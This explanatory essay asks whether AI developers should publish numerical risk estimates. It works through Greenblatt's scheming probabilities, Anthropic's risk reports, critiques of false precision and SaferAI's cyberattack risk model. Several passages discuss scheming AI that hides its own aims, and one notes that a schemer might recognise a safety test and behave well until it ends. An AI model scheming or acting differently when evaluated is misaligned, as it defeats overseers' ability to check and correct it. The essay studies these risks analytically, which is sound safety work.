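Numbers would also make it easier to compare one report with the next, since a phrase such as "very low" can stay the same while the risk halves or doubles. Individual researchers sometimes use numbers to record a change of mind. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* estimates the chance that an AI schemes, meaning that it hides aims of its own and works against its developers. For the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, the writer's estimate fell from about 25% to about 15%. The writer's reasons for optimism therefore nearly halved the odds, from 1:3 to about 1:5.7. Readers who find those reasons overwhelming or worthless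 can see exactly where they disagree. However, the 25% is what the writer "might have guessed" in 2022, and a figure published that year would have been better evidence.

Comparing companies is harder, because two figures are comparable only if they cover the same event. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that companies often measure a model's marginal risk against a baseline. That baseline might be a world in which attackers have no AI, or one in which they have only the models of 2023. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicate in their frameworks that they also consider what competitors' models can already do.

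The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of two models by risk. Suppose the annual chance of some attack is 0.1% without AI and 0.4% with the models already on the market. Company A measures against a world without AI and reports that its model would add 0.3 percentage points, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.4%. Company B measures against the existing market and reports that its model would add 0.05 points, raising the chance from 0.4% to 0.45%. B's figure is a sixth of A's, even though B's model is more dangerous. Readers would probably be more wary of comparing "low" with "very low" than of comparing 0.3 with 0.05, so in this case numbers could do more harm than words.

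A common definition would fix most of this, whether the risk was stated in words or numbers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, tried something close to this. It assessed the danger of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company outside its control, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. With the same event, period and assessor for each company, even a ranking in words would be informative. Probabilities would also show how large the gaps between companies were.

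### Weighing the risk against the benefits

A company that keeps building and releasing models has decided that the risk is worth taking, whether or not it has put a number on it. SaferAI illustrates this with a kind of conversation its staff say they have had many times. One person thinks the safeguards for a certain capability level are too weak, because a particular scenario could kill more than a million people and is quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5%. Asked whether 5% is acceptable, the second person says yes, because it would be hard to get much lower and the risk of inaction is at least as high. Their argument about safeguards turns out to be a disagreement about how much risk to accept, which no test of a model could settle.

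Suppose a company uses expected value to decide whether to deploy a model. Let B be the benefit of deployment, L the loss in a catastrophe and p the probability of that catastrophe. Deployment makes sense only if p × L is less than B, so p must be less than B ÷ L. If the company valued the benefits of a year's deployment at $20 billion and the loss at $10 trillion, it would have to believe that p was below 0.2% to go ahead. If it deploys the model and declines to discuss p, it has still made that judgement, but nobody outside the company can examine it.

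This supports a slightly weaker claim than SaferAI's. The decision implies only an upper limit on the company's estimate of the probability, and the estimate itself could be 0.1% or one in a million. The limit also depends on B and L, which the company may never have settled on. Still, Anthropic must have some view of all three to say that the benefits of its work outweigh the risks. Collman and colleagues ask it to publish both the risk it causes and the reduction in risk it expects from its research, because part of its case for existing is that its work makes AI safer overall.

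Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who works mainly on scheming, guesses that a company under no outside pressure could acceptably go ahead, without delaying to make its AI safer, if it kept existential risk below about 0.25% over its whole lifetime. Greenblatt weighs that risk against the deaths that a delay might cause. About 0.7% of people die each year, as do about 0.2% of those under 50 in rich countries, and the technology might save many of them. Greenblatt has some sympathy for a higher limit, such as 1%. Because the limit and the reasoning are explicit, a reader who disagrees can say which part is wrong, for example that it gives too much weight to speculative medical benefits or too little to future generations.

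The decision argument holds only if the number could change the decision, and Greenblatt doubts that it often would. Greenblatt thinks AI companies probably wouldn't pause even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk every year, because a long pause would ruin their competitive position and leave AI development to others. Some might pause if they put the risk above 50%. If that is right, a company would act the same way whether its estimate was 0.1% or 5%. A legislature might respond differently to the two estimates, which is a reason to publish the figure instead of only calculating it.

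### The "achievable path" dispute

In April 2026, Greenblatt put numbers on one of Anthropic's phrases. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and added that "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so".

Greenblatt replied that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had such a path if AI advanced as fast as the company expected. Greenblatt used "low" to mean that a reasonable evaluator, judging in advance, would put the total existential risk imposed by Anthropic below 2%, and "achievable" to mean more than 10% likely to work. Greenblatt was therefore claiming that Anthropic had at most a one-in-ten chance of getting its risk under 2% while building powerful AI within five years. Greenblatt also said that Anthropic would probably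 not cause a catastrophe. The two claims are compatible because a risk of 10%, for example, would be far above the 2% limit, but the catastrophe would still be unlikely.

Greenblatt added that, as far as he could tell, many Anthropic employees did not believe in such a path either, so the sentence seemed incorrect or misleading. Anthropic replied that it had meant only the specific alignment failures found in Mythos Preview, not every future one. On April 10 it replaced the sentence with one saying that, "for at least the alignment failure modes we have identified in Mythos Preview", it sees an achievable path "to significant improvement".

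The edit limited which failures the claim covered, a change Anthropic explained in its changelog. It also replaced the goal of keeping risks low with "significant improvement", a change Anthropic didn't mention there. A company could improve a great deal and still leave the risk high. Later in the document, Anthropic had written that it saw no fundamental barriers to speeding up its work on safeguards enough. It now limited that statement to "current and near-future capability levels". It kept its overall rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models" and added no probabilities.

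The figures probably played only a small part in this. Greenblatt had first made the objection without numbers, and Anthropic's answer addressed the scope of the sentence, not whether 2% or 10% was right. The suggestion that Anthropic's own staff disbelieved the sentence may have mattered more. The figures did rule out the easy reply that Greenblatt simply had a stricter idea of "low" than Anthropic. A limit of 2% is eight times looser than the 0.25% Greenblatt had proposed earlier, and few people would call a 2% chance of existential catastrophe strict.

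### How much evidence it would take to rule out scheming

Greenblatt has also used numbers to work out how much evidence a company would need to dismiss the danger of scheming. In *How will we update about scheming?* (January 2025), Greenblatt put the chance of scheming at about 25% for the first AIs capable of making top human experts obsolete. In a separate discussion of similarly capable systems, Greenblatt estimated that the chance would fall to around 3% if everything researchers could learn from an AI's design, its behavior and experiments on deliberately misaligned models turned out favorably. Greenblatt gave such favorable results only about a 15% chance. Getting from 3% to the 0.25% limit would take a further safety case with a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1.

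A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds, because each piece of evidence multiplies or divides the odds by its ratio. A 3% chance of scheming is odds of 3 to 97. Evidence that favors safety by 13 to 1 changes these odds to 3 to 1,261 (97 × 13). The new probability is 3 ÷ 1,264, or about 0.24%.

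| Stage | Likelihood ratio in favor of safety | Chance of scheming afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | 25% |
| All the foreseeable evidence is favorable | About 10.8 to 1 | 3% |
| Further safety case | 13 to 1 | About 0.24% |

The figures in the example are correct. Reaching 0.25% requires a ratio of about 12.3 to 1, so Greenblatt's 13 is the next whole number, and a ratio of 12 would leave the probability at 0.26%. Getting from the original 25% to 0.25% would require evidence that, as a whole, favors safety by 133 to 1.

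For a clean result to provide a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1 against scheming, a test that honest models always passed would have to catch 12 of every 13 schemers. But a capable schemer might recognize the test and behave well until it was over. If half of schemers did so, the ratio would be only 2 to 1, and a clean result would lower the probability of scheming from 3% to about 1.5%.

The example assumes that scheming always ends in catastrophe. If it did so only half the time, a ratio of about 6 to 1 would be enough. But the example also allots the whole 0.25% to scheming, leaving nothing for other dangers Greenblatt counts, such as theft of the model or insiders using it to seize power. Greenblatt would allow part of the 13 to come from control, meaning measures that stop a scheming model from doing harm. Control doesn't make scheming less likely, so its effect is calculated by simple division,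 and a tenfold reduction in harm would turn 3% into 0.3%, still just over the limit. Greenblatt saw perhaps a 40% chance that a company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without becoming uncompetitive.

Anthropic reasoned similarly about Mythos Preview but gave no figures. According to a summary by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, Anthropic argued that its assessment would likely have detected the model's misalignment if the model had been coherently misaligned. Suppose someone began with a 5% suspicion of such misalignment, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result would lower that suspicion to about 2% if "likely" means 60%, or to about 0.26%, roughly an eighth of that, if it means 95%.

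The starting estimate matters at least as much. Greenblatt believes that other well-regarded safety experts have broadly similar views, and that even those two to four times more optimistic would not expect to confidently rule out scheming. The arithmetic supports this, because someone who started at about 6% and saw the same favorable evidence would end at about 0.6%. But if someone who agreed about the strength of that evidence had started at 1%, they would end at about 0.09%, well inside the limit, and would not need the further safety case.

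## The case against publishing probabilities

Greenblatt's result depended heavily on a starting estimate of 25% that did not come from any experiment. Opponents of numerical estimates think every probability of AI catastrophe rests on similar guesses. They can grant that verbal ratings are vague, but they think developers don't know enough to be more exact, so publishing "0.1%" would make a guess look like a finding. Legislators and the public might then rely on it, even though the company that chose the assumptions also has a product to release.

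### What could justify a probability

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by citing past frequencies, a model of how the event would come about, or a record of accurate forecasts. They argue that none of these supports estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI.

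Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and the choice of comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, researchers have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these comparisons whether anybody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that these are the main sources of uncertainty.

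A good model can make up for missing data. Scientists have never watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, and no theory of either is nearly as reliable as the physics of impacts.

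That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The general forecasters' median was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds. A good record of forecasting elections doesn't settle which group to believe, because that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

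Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine. If officials banned the open release of some models, they would have to justify the ban to everyone who stood to benefit from those models, and quoting an expert's 10% estimate of the risk would not be enough.

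In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy, and say the forecasts may help companies. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, but want them to explain clearly the process and evidence behind each figure. They are mainly concerned with high estimates, because people cite those in favor of restrictions. Developers' risk reports give low estimates, but Anthropic uses its low ratings to justify exposing the public to the remaining risk, so the public has a similar claim to an explanation.

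The residual risk from one company's models over a year is also a narrower question than the risk of human extinction by 2100. Analysts can count past chemical attacks and measure how often a filter fails, but they have no comparable record of models with hidden goals. The case against publishing a probability is therefore stronger for catastrophe from misalignment than for attacks with known chemical weapons.

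Since 2024 the two have extended the objection from probabilities to cost-benefit analysis as a whole. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that it can be unclear whether a policy will help or harm. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. Even a reliable probability of catastrophe wouldn't show whether such a policy made people safer. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own main assumptions turned out to be wrong. Above all they recommend resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

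*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns against "the false comfort of prediction." *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) adds that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated ones, especially if investment in resilience could address the same danger. The 2025 essay also calls greater transparency helpful whichever view of AI is right, and favors requirements to report harmful incidents. A risk report with test results and incident counts would fit this approach well, with or without a percentage.

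Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about existential risk than they are, but has some sympathy with their standards of evidence. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence. Strict rules help people with different starting beliefs to agree, but they work slowly. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, 94 years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Developers release new models every few months, and each time somebody has to judge the risk with the evidence available.

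### How a guess gains authority

False precision can arise without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a developer asks a specialist how likely it is that a safeguard has a serious hidden flaw. The specialist says perhaps one in ten, but wouldn't be surprised by one in 100 or one in two. An analyst multiplies the 10% by two other estimates, 12% and 25%, to get 0.3%. The developer publishes the 0.3% with a page of caveats, and a newspaper prints the figure without them. A legislator then compares it with another company's 0.1% and concludes that the first company is three times as dangerous. But the specialist's range, from one in 100 to one in two, would put the first company's figure anywhere from 0.03% to 1.5%.

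Something similar happened to the figure Evan Hubinger gave in September. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes his original post, in which he wrote "I personally think it is >10%". The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* opens with the number and attributes the claim to an Anthropic safety researcher, but it leaves out "personally", which showed that the estimate was his own opinion.

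Narayanan and Kapoor point out that readers tend to trust numbers because numbers usually come from an established method. Readers also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described her own estimate of 15% for AI doom as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times smaller. They argue that experts express vague fears as numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears.

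A calculated figure can also leave out the chance that the calculation is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, who favor a careful use of numbers, give a formula for including it:

Overall risk = (chance the safety argument is right × risk if it is right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if it is wrong)

Suppose a developer's analysis puts the annual risk at 0.01%. Its staff are 90% confident in the analysis, and they think the risk would be 5% if it were mistaken. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.01% plus 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.51%. More than 98% of that comes from the possibility of a mistake, so if the developer published only the 0.01%, it would understate the risk it believes in by a factor of about 50. Publishing the overall figure instead doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that no model can estimate the probability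 that it is wrong, so the 10% and the 5% have to be guesses.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a case in which relying on numbers did harm. Engineers had serious concerns about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on quantitative estimates that did not adequately account for unknowns.

### Where a single probability stops being informative

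Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, distinguishes four kinds of incomplete knowledge. The definitions below follow his *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, with AI examples added.

| Condition | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Nothing essential: analysts know the possible outcomes and their probabilities | How often a filter misses requests drawn from a fixed test set |
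| Uncertainty | Reliable probabilities | Whether a group will try to build a novel biological weapon in the next decade |
| Ambiguity | Agreement about which outcomes matter and how to compare them | Whether a chemical attack that kills 60 people is a catastrophe |
| Ignorance | Knowledge of what the possible outcomes are | A route to catastrophe that is missing from Anthropic's list of eight |

A single probability works well under what Stirling (2010) calls risk in *Keep it complex*, and he accepts such methods for general road and airline safety statistics and for familiar diseases. Under uncertainty, a probability reflects one of several sets of assumptions that reasonable experts might hold. Under ambiguity, two developers can publish different figures and both be right, because they have answered different questions. Under ignorance, a figure covers only the dangers that somebody thought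 of. Chemists long regarded certain halogenated hydrocarbons as harmless, and a careful estimate of their dangers at that time would have left out the damage they were doing to the ozone layer.

Stirling's main example is nuclear power. Regulators used models to estimate that a given reactor would suffer a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. After one meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, Stirling puts the actual rate at higher than one in 4,000 reactor-years. With about 400 reactors in the world, that means a large release about every ten years, rather than every 2,500 years or more as the regulators' estimate implied. The three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause, so it may be fairer to count them as one accident. That would halve the rate to about one in 8,000, still more than 100 times the regulators' estimate.

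Narrow ranges can mislead too. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, many of which gave a tiny range of uncertainty or none at all. The studies' results differed by many orders of magnitude, and a reader could use them to defend almost any ranking of the technologies. Each range reflected only its own study's assumptions, so it did not show how much the answer would change under different ones.

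Stirling recommends that experts publish several interpretations and state the assumptions behind each, not that they avoid numbers. The Bank of England does this when it reports the differing recommendations of the committee members who set interest rates. Stirling also criticizes expert committees that negotiate an agreed opinion in words when their members disagree. By that standard, Anthropic's single rating for automated research has the same defect as a single percentage, because the company's staff had not agreed on a likelihood.

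### Calculating confidence in a safety argument

A developer might hope to calculate a figure from the structure of its safety case rather than guess. Engineers have proposed ways to do this since the 1990s. These methods start from an assurance argument, the part of a safety case that links the evidence to the claim that a system is safe. Experts score each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into a level of confidence in the final claim.

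NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found little evidence that any of them gave trustworthy answers. The best evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. The researchers then reproduced the inventors' worked examples where they could, and altered them to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine methods. The other three had no worked example that they could reproduce and adapt.

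One example that Graydon and Holloway altered was an argument that a system was safe because its engineers had dealt with 21 hazards. With favorable evidence on every hazard, the method gave the claim a score of 0.801 out of 1. When they made the evidence on one hazard strongly unfavorable, the score fell only to 0.765, and the method still accepted the argument. They then relabeled 19 of the other hazards as one large hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score dropped to 0.079, and the method rejected the argument.

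In another case, the inventors assumed 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, and their method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.4%. Someone using this method could therefore be almost certain that the engineers had overlooked some dangers and still be fairly sure that the system was safe. This matters for AI because Anthropic's argument about misalignment also relies on a list, in this case of eight pathways to catastrophe.

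A third method recorded how often failures happened separately from how severe they were, so it couldn't distinguish a system with frequent minor failures and rare disasters from one with frequent disasters and rare minor failures. The expected harm from the two systems differed by a factor of at least 100,000.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was "no plausible justification" for relying on a method to decide whether to deploy a critical system unless there was strong and direct evidence that the method worked. They warned that an untested numerical method could be riskier than an equally untested verbal one, because readers would trust it more. They also found no trustworthy source for the scores that experts would have to enter. They did not find fault with probability theory or show that verbal assessments were more accurate.

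Bloomfield and Rushby reply that analysts should check whether an argument is logically sound before they calculate anything. If the evidence on one hazard is bad, the claim that engineers have dealt with every hazard is unsupported, and analysts should not go on to the calculation. Anthropic's August report might have failed such a check, because Mowshowitz found its overall rating inconsistent with the rating of one part. To account for hazards missing from the list, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence that engineers have eliminated the listed hazards by confidence that the list is complete. If the first is 90% and the second is 85%, the result is 76.5%. They would reject the argument outright if confidence that the list is complete were close to zero.

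This deals with the worst counterexamples, although Bloomfield and Rushby admit that one weak claim among many has little effect on their result. Their defense consists of reasoning and worked examples, whereas Graydon and Holloway had asked for evidence that different analysts would reach similar figures and that systems with low scores had more accidents.

The study concerns confidence in an argument, not the probability of a catastrophe. An expert can estimate that probability without using any of the 12 methods. The study is a good reason to distrust a developer that feeds dozens of "strong", "moderate" and "weak" grades into a formula and publishes the result as its risk estimate.

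### Choosing convenient inputs

A developer that calculates its own risk can choose assumptions that produce the figure it needs. Stirling writes that interested parties have "strong incentives" to do this, and a published limit gives them a figure to aim for. Suppose the limit is 0.01% a year and a company's honest estimate is 0.3%, the product of five uncertain factors. Halving all five divides the estimate by 32, to 0.0094%, just under the limit. Experts might easily disagree twofold about each factor, so no single change would look dishonest.

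The analysts might skew the result without meaning to, by rechecking their assumptions whenever it is too high and stopping once it is acceptable. Anthropic's published ranges for novel weapons would allow this, since the result can vary by a factor of 400 while every input stays within its range.

Companies can also define the event in a way that lowers the probability they publish. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for such thresholds and warned that a developer could argue for a higher death toll to put its system in a lower risk class. In the invented case of the chemical attack, raising the threshold from 50 deaths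 to 1,000 would reduce the published probability from 0.3% to 0.01% without making the models any safer.

### Whether words avoid these problems

Much of this case also applies to verbal ratings, which rest on the same guesses but don't show them. A figure published with its inputs comes closer to the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to give. Their objection still applies when a government decides whether to restrict AI based on a percentage whose basis nobody can examine.

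A company can also choose words to suit itself at least as easily as numbers. If it halves five inputs, critics can trace the change, but it can replace "low" with "very low" without changing anything else that outsiders can see. Anthropic cautiously chose "low" over "very low" in August, but it could just as freely have chosen "very low". The incentive objection is strongest when a company sets its own numerical limit, picks its own inputs and lets nobody outside repeat the calculation. A figure that meets such a limit may deserve less trust than one published without a limit.

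The objection about false precision is harder to dismiss. A range such as 0.01% to 5% is openly imprecise, but a journalist can still quote one end of it. Verbal ratings can also be misread. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Numbers at least make some errors easier to find. The nuclear industry's figure of one in a million was specific enough for four meltdowns to discredit it, while a rating of "very low" could still have been defended after them. This is little help if only a disaster can reveal the error. A developer that publishes a figure should also expect some readers to trust it too much, whatever caveats it adds.

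Such replies don't address what Stirling calls ignorance. A company's analysis can't supply a figure like Collman and colleagues' 5% for unanticipated routes to catastrophe, because that figure covers whatever the analysis missed. Saying that the list of dangers is incomplete would tell readers almost as much. But if the company publishes a total that leaves out unanticipated routes, it in effect sets their probability at zero.

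## Intermediate proposals: thresholds, ranges and partial models

Estimates that leave out unforeseen dangers may still be good enough for narrower uses, such as choosing the test score at which a developer should add safeguards. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues recommended a similar approach, in which companies set risk thresholds, use these to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

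### From a risk limit to a test score

Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most one successful biological attack per 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. Its analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt an attack. The model may therefore raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.001 ÷ 10, or one in 10,000. The analysts then judge which score on a test of laboratory knowledge corresponds to a rise of that size, and the company uses that score as its capability threshold. If safeguards would keep nine of the ten groups from using the model, the company could tolerate a rise of one in 1,000 for the remaining group, so it could set a higher threshold for a model with them.

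After that, testers only have to measure the score. The company still has to guess the number of groups and the link between scores and attacks, but it can do so before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. But a bad guess would put the threshold in the wrong place. If 100 groups a year made an attempt, the company would be allowing ten times as much risk as it intended, no matter how carefully the testers worked.

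Koessler and colleagues think that setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that the risk is acceptable. But they consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and they worry that a threshold would encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and to count for more if the estimates improve. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much.

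At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by risk or by capability. The main developers chose capability, so most of them adopted only the last part of the recommendation. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no amount.

Capability thresholds are easier to check than risk only if they are precise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A threshold such as "significantly help" is hard to test for much the same reason as a risk rating of "low", because both terms are vague.

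### A ransomware attack in six steps

To turn a risk limit into a capability threshold, a company needs a model of how capabilities lead to harm. SaferAI has tried to supply one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

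The analysts began by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. They narrowed 560 possible combinations to nine by favoring attacks that were common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI. In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The group gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

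The analysts then break the scenario into four factors: the number of groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They divide each attempt into stages, such as entering the network, gaining an administrator's privileges and spreading to other machines. They estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the attackers have got through the previous one, so they can multiply the probabilities to get the chance of success.

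The third step is a baseline without AI, which the team drew from industry surveys, government agencies and past cases. Its most likely values were ten groups, 200 attempts each, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Some of these inputs are shaky. The damage includes $165,000 for ransom, because the team assumed that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. It got the second figure by multiplying a survey's figure of about $106,000 by five, the ratio of the mean to the median in earlier data. Without this questionable adjustment, the damage per attack would fall by only about 16%, since most of the cost is in recovery. The number of groups matters far more, because the team's range of 1 to 40 would on its own put the total anywhere from $10 million to $410 million.

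To account for AI, the analysts needed something they could measure, so they chose two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws from programs that pay people to find them. They linked each factor to one of the two, sometimes only because they had nothing better. For ransom negotiations they used Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt data, but they considered neither benchmark ideal.

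The fifth step is to ask experts what the scores imply. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated, for instance, how likely the group would be to break into the network if it had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the project, this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented security experts.

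Finally, analysts combine the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to find how often each total occurs. Multiplying all the lowest values together and then all the highest would give a needlessly wide range, because the factors are unlikely to be at their extremes all at once. The simulation also allows for lopsided ranges. Under the formula that Murray and colleagues use for quantities, a most likely value of ten groups with extremes of 1 and 40 gives a mean of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6, or 13.5. The $102 million figure is the product of most likely values, so it probably understates the average annual loss.

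### What the ransomware model found

The table gives the most likely value for four of the inputs, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in parentheses. The figures with AI come from the simulated experts.

| Input | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
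| Chance of encrypting data and blocking recovery | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |

For every input, the estimated effect of AI is small compared with the uncertainty about the world without it. With AI, the most likely number of groups rises from 10 to 12, but the analysts' estimates without AI already ranged from 1 to 40. The model is therefore better for estimating how much AI multiplies the risk than for estimating the risk in dollars.

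Even the multiple depends heavily on who makes the estimates. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. They disagreed mainly about quantities such as the number of groups, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. If two of these quantities are each 70% too low, the total is too low by a factor of 11.

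In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the model's results implied that the best AI of late 2025 made attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its mean even if nobody thinks the risk has fallen. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

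The figures aren't estimates of residual risk either, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which leaves out the developer's safeguards. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they omitted it because determined attackers could still get past those of most systems. They also assume that defenders don't improve, and warn that their method probably understates the risk where rare disasters account for much of the harm. A developer would have to address all of these limitations before putting such a figure in a risk report.

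The link to benchmarks also became outdated quickly. When the team ran its simulations in October 2025, it used 55% as the best score on Cybench. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark for their own model because it could no longer distinguish between strong systems.

A commenter on SaferAI's account questioned whether the detailed breakdown was worthwhile, because experts who estimate the total annual damage directly can allow for things the model omits. For example, more profitable attacks might attract more criminals, and heavier losses might lead companies to improve their defenses. The commenter also argued that if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, the model only hides their disagreement. One of the project's researchers replied that people asked for a total may be imagining different scenarios, and that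 a breakdown shows where the risk comes from. But SaferAI had not tested which approach gives more accurate totals. A developer could publish both, since a large gap between them would suggest that its experts thought the model omitted something important.

Other groups are working on similar models. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, and divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, use Bayesian networks, as SaferAI does. These diagrams connect the factors in a scenario and specify how the probability of each depends on the others.

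### Different answers for different harms

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive minimum thresholds that every company could share. They chose expected harm as the common measure for misuse because the companies' own thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm that would follow. Expected harm also depends on how a company releases a model, so the same model can pose an acceptable risk when used inside the company and an unacceptable one when released to the public.

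One analysis of AI-enabled cybercrime multiplies the number of attempts at each type of attack by the chance of success and the damage per success, first with AI and then without it. The difference is the harm AI adds. The analysis starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On its assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. The analysis compares this with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from California's SB 53. The comparison is loose because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is an annual total made up mostly of small crimes.

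Anterola and colleagues chose nearly all the other inputs themselves and describe the results as illustrative. Still, the added harm would remain far above the reference level with a lower baseline or better defenses. It scales with the baseline, so a baseline of $100 billion would give about $13.6 billion. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help, but about 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill crime such as phishing, and if better defenses prevented all of that, $18.25 billion would remain.

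The calculation is less useful for judging safeguards. To bring $67.9 billion below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. Anterola and colleagues have no measurements of whether vetting customers and monitoring their use achieve this.

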